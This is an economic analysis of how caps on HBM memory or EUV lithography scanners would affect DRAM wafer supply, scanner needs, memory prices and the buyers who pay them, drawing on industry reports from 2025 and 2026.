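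Memory makers already have a reason to move wafers from HBM to ordinary memory. According to TrendForce, they have earned more from a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules than from a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects them to adjust their output to HBM prices. The first sign of this may have come in the second quarter, when SK hynix's HBM shipments fell 7.4% short of analysts' forecasts while its conventional DRAM slightly beat them, according to S&P Global (2026). Problems with HBM4 yields or customer approval could also explain the shortfall.

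Without a cap, memory makers would have less reason to shift wafers to DDR5 in 2027 than in 2026. 鲍 reports in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* that Micron has sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, which narrows the gap in profit margins between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

### How much AI companies would take

AI servers use a great deal of ordinary memory. Micron says its newest LPDDR modules for servers allow more than 50 terabytes in one rack. The 72 Rubin chips in such a rack carry about 21 terabytes of HBM. In wafers, that is

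At 3,500 GB per wafer, 50,000 GB of LPDDR takes about 14 wafers, and at 1,200 GB per wafer, 21,000 GB of HBM takes about 17 wafers.

The ordinary memory in a fully equipped rack therefore takes up almost as much DRAM manufacturing capacity as its HBM. This split also makes sense of Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt. If 17 out of every 31 of those wafers are HBM, they provide enough HBM for about 390,000 Rubin chips, or 2.6 kilowatts per chip. That is much more plausible than the 1.4 kilowatts per chip implied by counting all the wafers as HBM.

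If an HBM cap stopped a rack from being built, it would free 31 wafers instead of 17, and the gain for other buyers would be larger than 28%. But AI companies could instead build machines that use LPDDR5X, which takes about 2.4 times as many wafers as HBM4 for the same bandwidth. Replacing 20% of the lost bandwidth this way would use 49% of the freed wafers.

| Case | Using the 2026 share | Using the 2027 share |
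|---|---|---|
| HBM banned, all wafers switched | 28% | 43% |
| HBM banned, first year without notice | 21% | 32% |
| HBM banned, 20% of bandwidth replaced with LPDDR5X | 14% | 22% |
| HBM cut by a quarter | 7% | 11% |
| HBM cut by a quarter, 20% of lost bandwidth replaced | 4% | 5% |

The table leaves out the LPDDR that unbuilt racks would free, because operators might use it in other servers. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will take 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. If those percentages also hold for DRAM bits, subtracting HBM leaves data centres with 45% to 67% of ordinary DRAM. Data centres would compete with phone and PC makers for the freed supply.

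Even the largest gain wouldn't meet all demand. In November 2026, Kota Nosaka, president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were getting about 50% of the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). A 28% increase would raise that to about 64%. The real shortfall is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since buyers in a shortage tend to order more than they need.

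The freed wafers would matter most to buyers without long contracts. 鲍 reports that customers have already committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. Joseph Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. If Micron has promised three quarters of its ordinary DRAM, a quarter is left for everyone else. A 28% increase in total output, none of it yet promised to a buyer, would more than double that quarter.

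### How many scanners a DRAM line needs

For an EUV cap, the calculation starts with the number of scanners behind each wafer:

scanners = wafers a month × EUV layers ÷ passes per scanner a month.

A line that starts 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers needs 500,000 passes a month. At Patel's speed of 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, a scanner makes about 49,000 passes a month, so the line needs about 10 scanners. Chen estimates that it needs 20.

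Chen's figure comes from SK hynix's order for nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion) of EUV equipment, disclosed on 24 March 2026. Chen assumes that the order covers 40 scanners and that half of them will support 100,000 extra wafers a month on the 1c node by early 2027. With one scanner per layer, five scanners form a chain that can print a complete wafer. Twenty scanners make four chains, so each chain must process 25,000 wafers a month, or 833 a day, which is 43 an hour at 80% uptime.

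He argues that SK hynix would not buy more scanners than it needs. Since 15 would have been enough at 58 wafers an hour each, he concludes that they run at less than about 50, perhaps because DRAM patterns need a high dose of light or because the machines often stop for cleaning. At 174 wafers an hour each, five scanners could do the whole job.

Other readings of the order weaken that conclusion. Bernstein analyst David Dao counts about 30 scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. The sum also covers installation and other machinery needed to run the scanners, as Seok reports, so dividing it by the price of a scanner overstates the count. The deliveries run until December 2027 and go to the M15X plant in Cheongju and the new Yongin complex. However, ING analyst Marc Hesselink thinks SK hynix placed part of the order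 early to secure machines before its competitors, which would mean it did buy more than it needs at first.

If half of Dao's 30 scanners serve the same 100,000 wafers, and 1c uses six EUV layers as later press reports say, then each scanner makes

600,000 ÷ 15 = 40,000 passes a month.

| Basis | Passes per scanner a month | Scanners per 100,000 wafers a month at five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 49,000 | 10 |
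| Chen | 25,000 | 20 |
| Dao's count, half the order, six layers | 40,000 | 12 or 13 |

The evidence favours a number closer to Patel's. Chen's method needs both the number of scanners and the number of wafers they will process, and SK hynix has published neither. However, Patel uses a round figure for the speed of all EUV scanners, and they may run more slowly than average on DRAM layers.

### What a wafer loses without EUV

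By the figure in Micron's technology brief, a 1-gamma wafer holds over 30% more bits than a 1-beta wafer, so a wafer that stays on 1-beta holds

1 − (1 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 23%

fewer bits than it would on 1-gamma. Micron credits EUV with the gain in one place, but the same brief also describes new transistors and a redesigned circuit layout. An earlier node, 1-alpha, raised density by 28% with multi-patterning alone. SemiAnalysis sees the main obstacles to denser DRAM elsewhere, in capacitors that hold very few electrons and the circuits that have to read them. The 23% is therefore an upper estimate of what Micron would lose.

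SK hynix could lose more, because its newest node without EUV is 1z, two generations behind 1b. Judging by the densities of its 1z DDR4 and 1b DDR5 dies, a 1z wafer holds about 31% fewer bits than a 1b wafer. That would be the immediate loss if SK hynix had to stop using EUV before developing a DUV version of 1b.

The company could instead keep its newer designs and print the EUV layers with DUV multi-patterning, which takes up clean-room space. Suppose again that each replaced layer adds ten steps and that each step ruins 0.1% of the dies. Ordinary DRAM takes about 700 steps, so replacing five layers adds 50 steps, or 7%. If floor space rises in proportion, a full clean room can process about 7% fewer wafers. Lower yields cost another 5%, which leaves

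0.933 × 0.951 ≈ 89% of the original output.

| Response | Bits from the same clean room, compared with the newest node using EUV |
|---|---|
| Newest node, five EUV layers replaced with DUV | 11% fewer |
| Micron stays on 1-beta | Up to 23% fewer |
| SK hynix stays on 1b and replaces its four EUV layers | About 30% fewer |

The last row combines the 23% loss from staying a node behind with the space and yield lost to 40 extra steps. The step counts are invented, but they matter less than the node. Doubling the steps per layer would raise the combined loss only from 30% to about 36%. The calculation leaves out the floor space SK hynix would regain by removing EUV scanners, which are very large.

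Developing a working process would be harder than getting the DUV machines, which Hesselink estimates take three to six months to deliver. Only Micron has made fifth-generation DRAM without EUV, and nobody has yet made the sixth generation that way in volume.

### Clean rooms are the limit until about 2028

Patel attributes the current shortage of factory space to the last slump. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. The market recovered slowly and didn't boom until 2025, and the companies took another three to six months after prices rose to start construction. A new factory takes about two years to build, so he expects little room for new machines before late 2027 or 2028. He thinks scanners will become the main limit on AI chips in 2028 or 2029.

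TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* puts the time from groundbreaking to meaningful output at three to five years. Micron told investors in June 2026 that permits, power supplies and a shortage of skilled workers slow construction. The factories that could relieve the shortage are due over several years. The dates below come from Micron, EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware, and from Wccftech's *Memory Makers Rush to Build New Facilities* for Samsung's P4 and *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) for its P5.

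| Factory | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Samsung P4, South Korea | Completion in late 2026, adding 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month |
| SK hynix Yongin, South Korea | First clean room in February 2027 |
| Micron's first Idaho plant | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung P5, South Korea | Output starts to grow in 2028 |
| Micron's new Hiroshima plant, Japan | Machines move in during the second half of 2028 |
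| Micron's second Idaho plant | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| Micron's New York plant | Supply from 2030 |

A new clean room can't produce chips until equipment is installed. SK Securities, quoted in SemiWiki (2026), expects large equipment purchases in South Korea only after the new buildings are finished in the first half of 2027.

In the meantime, makers are finding more space for DRAM. Micron says its competitors are moving clean-room space from flash memory to DRAM, and Patel says Micron bought a factory in Taiwan that had made older chips. But most of the growth in DRAM supply comes from newer nodes. Micron named 1-gamma as the main source of its DRAM growth in 2026.

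This gives EUV a role even while clean rooms are the limit. SK hynix's 1c node was expected to grow from 13% of its DRAM output in the second quarter of 2026 to 34% in the fourth. If 1c holds 30% more bits per wafer than 1b, that change alone raises total output by

(1 + 0.34 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 0.13 × 0.3) ≈ 1.06,

or 6% in half a year. Each 100,000 wafers a month that move from 1b to 1c need one or two extra EUV passes apiece, which takes two to four more scanners at Patel's speed and four to eight at Chen's. A ban on deliveries would therefore slow this growth too, but each scanner that SK hynix did without would cost it less than in a new factory, because most of the machines for the line are already there.

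The size of the loss also depends on how long the shortage lasts. Samsung expects it to get worse in 2027 and continue through 2028. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that both Korean companies expect shortages for years even though they are spending more on factories. Micron doesn't foresee supply catching up with demand. All three companies benefit if customers believe the shortage will last. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors have begun to worry about a glut instead. If the investors are right, an EUV cap would mostly remove surplus memory at first.

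### What each form of EUV cap would cost

An EUV cap can reduce current output or prevent growth. The three forms of cap differ in how much they do of each.

**A stop to new deliveries** would not reduce current output as long as ASML kept supplying parts and service. The lost growth can be estimated from SK hynix's order, which Dao puts at 30 scanners. At five EUV layers per wafer, they could support between 150,000 wafers a month on Chen's figures and 300,000 on Patel's. The three big makers' total output is roughly 1.7 million wafers a month, since HBM's 350,000 to 400,000 are about 22% of it. The order could therefore add the equivalent of 9% to 18% of current wafer output.

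SK hynix would still use its new clean rooms, though. If it filled them with 1z wafers, which hold 31% fewer bits, the loss would shrink to between 3% and 5% of the industry's output. A 5% loss is unlikely by 2028 because it would require clean rooms for 300,000 more wafers a month, three times the expansion that Chen describes. Samsung and Micron buy scanners too, so the total loss would be larger than the loss from this one order. Samsung and SK hynix would also lose the High-NA scanners they hope to use for DRAM in 2028.

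**A ceiling on installed scanners** would let companies replace old machines with faster ones. Patel estimates that the world has 250 to 300 EUV scanners and that ASML can make about 70 in 2026, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030. Without a cap, the number of scanners grows by about a quarter in a year. Under a ceiling, if owners replaced a tenth of their machines each year with ones 50% faster, capacity would grow by 5% a year. The ceiling would not reduce current output, but a company that kept its old scanners running would gain only space for DUV steps from a new clean room.

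**A ceiling on exposures** could reduce current output directly. If it allowed 25% fewer EUV passes than SK hynix uses today, the company would have to make a quarter fewer 1b wafers until it could replace one of the four EUV layers with DUV. Even if replacing one layer is as easy as the source in Chosun Biz thought, customers would still have to approve the changed chips. If approval took a year, SK hynix would lose up to a quarter of its 1b output that year, and afterwards only about 2%, because of extra steps and lower yield.

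A ceiling at today's level would have a stranger effect. It would make SK hynix think twice about its newest node. A 1b wafer takes four passes. If 1c holds 30% more bits, then the bits made per pass, counting a 1b wafer as 1, are:

- 1b, four layers: 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25
- 1c, five layers: 1.3 ÷ 5 = 0.26
- 1c, six layers: 1.3 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.22

If 1c uses six EUV layers, the same number of EUV passes would produce 13% less memory on 1c than on 1b. SK hynix would have a reason to stay on 1b or to print some 1c layers with DUV. Micron would not have this problem, because a 1-gamma wafer needs only one EUV pass and holds 30% more bits than a wafer made without EUV.

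| Form of cap | Current output | Growth until about 2028 | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new deliveries | Unchanged while service continues | Slower moves to newer nodes | Largest loss, as new clean rooms open without new scanners |
| Ceiling on installed scanners | Unchanged | Slightly slower | Slow growth from faster machines |
| Ceiling on exposures | Falls if the ceiling is below current use | Makers favour nodes with few EUV layers | Depends on DUV and new cell designs |

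If ASML also stopped servicing the installed scanners, SK hynix and Samsung would lose output before new clean rooms were finished. EUV saves floor space by replacing many DUV steps with one, so losing it would reduce output most while space is scarce.

The growth lost to a delivery ban would also be hard to recover if governments lifted the ban. Patel describes ASML's supply chain as more than ten thousand companies, some of them making hundreds or a few thousand mirrors a year. He doubts that ASML could expand quickly even with strong demand. After several years without orders for new machines, it would start from a smaller base.

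### Who would get scarce scanner time?

Memory makers and foundries buy the same EUV scanners, so a cap would make them compete for machines. One way to compare them is by revenue per EUV pass. In March 2026 Patel put DDR5 at about $12 a gigabyte, up from $3 to $4 the year before. SK hynix's 1b wafer holds about 3,500 gigabytes before yield losses. The table assumes a 3 nm wafer sells for $20,000, in line with figures often quoted in the trade press. The last column gives the revenue the company would lose for each EUV pass it had to give up, allowing for what it could still make without EUV.

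| Wafer | Revenue per wafer | EUV passes | Revenue per pass | Loss per pass given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix 1b DDR5 at $12 | $42,000 | 4 | $10,500 | $3,300 |
| SK hynix 1b DDR5 at $3.50 | $12,250 | 4 | $3,100 | $950 |
| Micron 1-gamma DDR5 at $12 | $54,600 | 1 | $54,600 | $12,600 |
| TSMC 3 nm | $20,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

At 2026 prices, memory makers could easily outbid foundries. SK hynix would lose about three times as much as TSMC for each pass it gave up, and Micron more than twelve times as much. At the prices of a year earlier, SK hynix and TSMC would have lost about the same amount per pass. Memory makers also have the money to outbid foundries. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

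This comparison uses the price that TSMC charges, which is far below what some of its customers would pay. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic. If TSMC tripled its price to $60,000 a wafer, the extra cost would be

55,000 × $40,000 = $2.2 billion,

or about 4% of the $50 billion that the data centre costs. Tripling the price would bring TSMC's revenue to $3,000 per pass, close to what SK hynix would lose. AI companies could therefore afford to keep their processors in production. Phone makers, who also use TSMC's newest processes, would find such an increase much harder to absorb. They could end up short of both processors and memory.

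So far, ASML hasn't allocated its scanners to the highest bidder. Patel says it has never raised its prices by more than the improvement in its scanners, and he doubts that it would sell to speculators. If a cap limited deliveries, ASML would probably serve the companies that ordered earliest, which favours SK hynix. If a cap limited installed scanners or exposures, each company would keep its present share unless governments let companies trade permits. At current prices, trading would move EUV capacity towards memory. Samsung could make the same shift without trading, because it runs both memory lines and a foundry.

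Giving DRAM makers more EUV scanner time wouldn't necessarily increase the supply of memory for phones and PCs. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise severalfold in 2027. If HBM again earns more revenue per wafer than DDR5, SK hynix would use its limited EUV passes for HBM first. An EUV cap without an HBM limit would then cause a disproportionate loss of ordinary memory output.

### Would CXMT gain?

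A cap would slow only CXMT's competitors, because CXMT uses no EUV. CSIS ranks CXMT as the fourth-largest DRAM maker. *Who Makes DRAM?* (Sean, 2026) puts the three leaders at 88% of world DRAM revenue, followed by CXMT and Taiwan's Nanya. *The Memory Wall* gave the leaders more than 95% in 2024, and CSIS still uses 95% in 2026. The sources may measure the market differently, but the newest figure suggests smaller makers are gaining share.

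Even so, CXMT could not fill a large gap quickly. Suppose an EUV cap left the three big makers 5% short of what they would have produced, the top of the range for a ban on SK hynix's order. That is equal to about 85,000 wafers a month. CXMT needs 76% more silicon than SK hynix for the same memory, so it would have to add

85,000 × 1.76 ≈ 150,000 wafers a month,

more than Samsung's P4 plant will bring. CXMT would need new clean rooms for them, which take as long to build in principle as anyone else's. It would also need American and Japanese machines, which are partly subject to export controls. If its competitors were switching EUV layers to DUV at the same time, they would be buying more of the DUV scanners that CXMT relies on.

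China may eventually supply those scanners itself. Patel thinks the country will have its own DUV technology by 2030 and could then make around 100 machines a year, compared with hundreds at ASML now, though he calls the figure of 100 a wild guess. He also expects China to have working EUV scanners by then, but not in large numbers. A cap that applied only to ASML would give China more reason to finish developing both.

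CXMT's other obstacle is finding customers. The Pentagon lists it among companies linked to the Chinese military, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have argued against opening the American market to Chinese memory. Apple has asked for permission to buy it. One proposal would allow American companies to use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. That would still help buyers elsewhere, because if Apple put CXMT's chips into iPhones for Chinese customers, it would need less memory from the three big makers, leaving more for other companies.

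Under an HBM cap, the three leaders would return up to 28% more ordinary memory to the market. It would compete directly with CXMT's main products, and the leaders' denser chips use less silicon per bit. If China stayed outside the agreement, CXMT could respond by moving wafers into HBM. Its HBM output is small, perhaps 15,000 wafers a month, so this shift would hardly reduce the world's supply of ordinary memory in the first years of a cap.

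## What would each cap do to memory prices, and who would pay?

An HBM cap would make ordinary memory cheaper, and a general EUV cap would make it more expensive. In both cases prices would change by a larger percentage than supply, because companies that need memory cut their purchases only slightly when it costs more. Buyers of cheap phones and PCs are the most exposed to higher prices, since the largest AI companies have long-term contracts that limit what they pay.

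### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Counterpoint Research estimates that global DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The number of bits sold rose by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price was

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

The 4% may instead be growth since the second quarter, because TechRadar describes it as the rise "in the quarter". If bits grew by 15% over the whole year, the price was about 4.1 times as high. Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter, $1.90 a gigabit or about $15 a gigabyte, fits either reading. Dylan Patel says DDR5 cost $3 to $4 a gigabyte before the boom.

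TrendForce's revenue estimates show when the rise happened. The table draws on TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) and *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, and on Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the second quarter's revenue divided by one plus its growth rate.

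| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | 31% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | 29% |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | 81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | 60% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | 24.5% |

Prices of individual chips rose even faster than the average. TechRadar, citing Fortune, gives the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) puts it at about $52 in October, the tenth record in a row. That is six times the price a year earlier. The average rose less partly because HBM prices are set once a year and some large buyers have price ceilings.

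Another widely quoted record price, $27.50 in October 2026, is for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip used in PCs (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The chip holds one gigabyte, so DDR4 now costs slightly more per gigabyte than the newer DDR5, which costs about $26. Manufacturers have cut DDR4 output faster than buyers could switch to newer memory. Rojas counts 19 monthly rises in a row, but Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) counts eight up to November. A month with no change would explain the difference if Rojas's source counted it as part of the run.

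Prices are still rising, but more slowly. In November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). For 2027, it forecast rises of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, the 2027 forecasts give a rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

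The spot market, where traders buy chips for immediate delivery, has already weakened. In mid-November, suppliers were cutting spot prices to clear their stock, while buyers held off, hoping prices would fall further (서, 2026, *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*). Industry sources told DIGITIMES, however, that they expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce expects total shipments to grow, so Han's sources probably mean the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

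### Why the shortage is not a test of a cap

Memory prices rose in 2025 and 2026 as demand grew and supply barely moved. A cap would change supply instead, so the price rise measures how tight the market became but doesn't directly show what would happen if memory makers lost 5% of their output.

To estimate that, one needs the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% price rise would cut purchases by about 2%. A simple model is

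quantity bought = size of demand × price^(−elasticity).

Comparing the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 in this model shows how much demand must have grown. With 4% more bits sold at 4.5 times the price, demand grew to

1.04 × 4.5^0.5 ≈ 2.2 times its old size at an elasticity of 0.5, or 1.04 × 4.5^0.2 ≈ 1.4 times at 0.2.

The same price record therefore fits two explanations. Either AI more than doubled the demand for memory and buyers were fairly flexible, or demand grew by 40% and buyers had almost no flexibility. A cap would be much more costly in the second case.

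### How elastic is the demand for memory?

There seems to be no published estimate of how elastic demand for memory is in today's market. Siebert and Zulehner (2008), in *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure*, modelled the DRAM industry with company data from 1974 to 2004, before AI data centres existed. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, call elasticity "a hot debate" and describe demand as elastic. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron face a third DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* describes demand as inelastic. Both descriptions may be right over different periods, because a laptop maker can't redesign its products in a month, but over several years it can fit less memory or write software that uses less.

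An illegal cartel provides some evidence from an actual cut in supply. Eleven DRAM makers coordinated their prices from 1999 to 2002, apart from several months in 2001 when they tried to drive the Korean company Hynix out of the market. Asmat (2016), in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, a paper by an economist at the US Department of Justice, compares the members' output with that of makers outside the cartel. The members cut output most on the oldest of three chip generations, the 16-megabit chip. Asmat's 95% confidence interval for that cut is 3.1% to 24.6%, and the chip's price rose by up to 25%. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price, both as logarithms, gives an elasticity between

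ln(1 ÷ 0.969) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 0.14 and ln(1 ÷ 0.754) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 1.3.

The range is wide, and the true figure for DRAM as a whole is probably in the lower part of it. Buyers of 16-megabit chips could switch to 64-megabit chips, whose price was falling, but buyers facing a cap on all new DRAM would have no such alternative.

Phones in 2026 suggest a low figure too. The market research firm IDC forecasts that phone shipments will fall by 16.7% this year. If phone makers paid three times as much for memory on average over the year (an assumption) and put the same amount in each phone, the elasticity was

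ln(1 ÷ 0.833) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.17.

If phone makers also put 10% less memory in each phone, the elasticity was about 0.26. This is only a rough check, because demand for phones could have changed for other reasons. Server buyers have also adjusted a little. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that some have moved from 96 and 128 GB modules to 32 and 64 GB modules. Elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 are therefore reasonable low and high cases for the first year or so.

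### What the two caps would do to prices

If demand stays the same, the model gives

new price ÷ old price = (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1 ÷ elasticity).

At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% loss of supply would multiply the price by 0.9^(−2) ≈ 1.23, a 23% increase. At an elasticity of 0.2, the multiplier would be 0.9^(−5) ≈ 1.69, a 69% increase. The table applies the formula to the gains and losses estimated earlier for each cap, and adds a 10% loss to represent a strict ceiling on exposures or a halt to ASML's servicing.

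| Case | Ordinary memory supply | Price at 0.5 | Price at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM banned, all wafers switched | +28% | −39% | −71% |
| HBM banned, 20% of bandwidth replaced with LPDDR5X | +14% | −23% | −48% |
| HBM cut by a quarter | +7% | −13% | −29% |
| No new EUV deliveries, low estimate | −3% | +6% | +16% |
| No new EUV deliveries, high estimate | −5% | +11% | +29% |
| Strict ceiling or no servicing | −10% | +23% | +69% |

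The price falls in the first two rows are probably overestimates, because companies put more memory in each device as it gets cheaper, and manufacturers cut production when prices drop far enough, as they did in late 2022. Even a 71% fall from $15 a gigabyte would leave the price at about $4.40, still above the price in the third quarter of 2025. An HBM ban would therefore reverse much of the recent increase but wouldn't make memory cheaper than it was before the rise.

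The effect of a ban on EUV deliveries should be measured against the price buyers would otherwise have paid in 2028 or later, which could be much lower than today's. According to Patel, Wang and Xie, earlier DRAM booms peaked within one or two years and ended when manufacturers built too much. After the boom of 1993 and 1994, companies announced about 50 factory projects in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60%. A ban would hold back the kind of expansion that ended those booms, so buyers would miss a price fall even if they never saw a sudden rise.

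In a deep slump the cap might not affect prices. Patel, Wang and Xie say factories can run at as little as 50% of capacity in a bad year, and a manufacturer with idle lines doesn't need more scanners.

Announcing either cap would also move prices before it affected production. TrendForce reports that cloud companies already have reason to stockpile memory because they expect a shortage of server memory in 2027. An announced EUV cap would give every buyer the same reason, and prices could jump years before the cap reduced wafer output.

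### The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan

Governments have restricted the memory trade before. In the 1980s American companies accused Japanese rivals of "dumping" DRAM, or selling it abroad below its fair value. Flamm explains in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* that US trade law had come to define fair value partly by a calculated cost, so a company could be guilty of dumping even if it charged no less abroad than at home. The US and Japanese governments signed the Semiconductor Trade Arrangement in 1986, and it took effect late that year.

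The economist Kenneth Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, describes how the trade ministry, MITI, controlled Japan's DRAM exports. MITI and the US government set minimum prices for these exports. Exporters needed a licence, which in practice meant that MITI had to approve the price. Foreign buyers had to register with the ministry, and the original manufacturer had to certify that it had made the chips. MITI also gave informal guidance on how much to send to each region, so that companies didn't favour one export market over another.

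Japanese manufacturers made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM, so the minimum export price worked as a minimum for the whole world. Memory prices had been falling for twenty years, but in 1987 and 1988 they rose substantially for the first time on record. Prices in Japan, where the minimum didn't apply, soon dropped below export prices.

Flamm thinks it "reasonable to suspect" that the agreement helped to cause the reversal, but he doesn't try to prove it in this paper, which is about measuring prices. The official US index showed prices for this type of memory falling by about 13% a year between 1981 and 1986. Flamm considers that a gross underestimate, so he built a new index from individual contracts. Anyone who wants to know what a cap did to prices would need to start collecting contract prices before the cap began.

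The case supports the basic prediction that restricting a few dominant suppliers raises prices for buyers everywhere. The market is about as concentrated now, with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earning 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals also have a similar chance to grow. Korean companies were still newcomers when they expanded in the 1990s, and CXMT's share of DRAM revenue has risen six percentage points in a year to 10%, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026).

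The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the 1986 agreement controlled prices and a cap would control quantities. A minimum price keeps memory expensive even when demand is weak. Under a quantity cap, the price can fall in a slump and has no built-in limit when demand is strong. A cap on scanners would affect Korean buyers as much as foreign ones, so it wouldn't create a cheap home market like Japan's. The closest equivalent would be China, if CXMT sold its output there first.

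### Long-term contracts decide who absorbs a loss

The model treats the market as a single pool of buyers, but many of the largest buyers have already reserved their supply. Burke and colleagues report that memory makers have signed three- to five-year agreements that commit 50% to 70% of their output to between 5 and 16 customers. Samsung plans to keep 30% to 40% of its capacity for customers without such agreements. Micron had 16 agreements covering 20% of its DRAM, and expects them eventually to bring in at least half of its revenue.

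Suppose contracts cover 65% of supply and manufacturers honour all of them. A 5% loss of total supply would then fall entirely on the other 35%, which would shrink by

5 ÷ 35 ≈ 14%.

The price for buyers without contracts would rise by 36% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than double at 0.2, compared with increases of 11% and 29% in the single-pool model. The estimates for buyers without contracts are upper estimates, because contract holders could resell memory they don't need. Flamm describes equipment makers doing this in the 1980s, when they ordered extra chips to get volume discounts and sold the surplus to brokers.

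Many of these contracts also limit the price. TrendForce estimates, according to Evertiq, that price ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. TrendForce predicted in July that most further rises in server memory prices would fall on customers without long-term contracts, and on extra orders from customers who have them. An EUV cap would add to the upward pressure on prices, but the cloud companies that build most AI data centres would be largely protected until their contracts ended.

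An HBM cap would help buyers without contracts by the same arithmetic. If HBM makers cut their HBM wafers by a quarter, they could make 7% more ordinary memory, and offering all of it to these buyers would increase their supply by 20%. However, manufacturers would choose what to make on the freed wafers, and server memory currently pays best.

### Why DDR5 earns more than HBM

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026, and it did in the first quarter. Manufacturers and customers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so those prices couldn't keep up with the rapid rise in ordinary memory prices, which large buyers negotiate monthly or quarterly.

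The comparison depends on revenue per wafer. A DDR5 wafer holds about 3,500 gigabytes and an HBM wafer about 1,200, so HBM has to sell for

3,500 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 2.9 times as much per gigabit

to earn the same. At Counterpoint's average of $1.90 a gigabit, that means about $5.50, which is the top of TrendForce's range of $3 to $5.50 for HBM4 in 2027. At the October contract price of a DDR5 chip, $3.25 a gigabit, HBM4 would need to cost about $9.50. Unless ordinary memory gets cheaper, HBM4 will probably still earn less per wafer than uncontracted DDR5 next year. It may earn more than the DDR5 that manufacturers sell under price ceilings.

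Memory makers keep expanding HBM anyway, probably because they have promised it to Nvidia and other customers and don't want to lose their place in the next generation.

Server memory, as well as HBM, is crowding out phones and PCs. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, although HBM revenue nearly doubled. Brady Wang of Counterpoint attributes the demand for conventional DRAM to AI agents, which do much of their work on ordinary server processors. An HBM cap would leave that demand in place. Manufacturers would probably turn many of the freed wafers into server modules first, and phone makers would benefit mainly because cloud companies would need less of the remaining supply.

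### Phones, PCs and consoles

IDC's forecast, quoted by Burke and colleagues, is that the average phone will cost $581 in 2026, up 27.6% in a year, while shipments fall by 16.7%. Total spending on phones would then change by

0.833 × 1.276 ≈ 1.06,

so buyers would spend 6% more money on 17% fewer phones. Part of the rise in the average comes from cheap models disappearing, so the price of any given phone has probably risen by less than 27.6%.

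Dylan Patel forecast in March 2026 that phone sales would drop to about 800 million a year. If companies shipped about 1.25 billion phones in 2025, that would be a fall of 36%, while IDC's forecast implies shipments of about 1.04 billion in 2026. The decline so far has been much smaller than Patel expected, but it could still get closer to his number. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments were down by about 20% in the latest figures, which is worse than IDC's forecast for the whole year.

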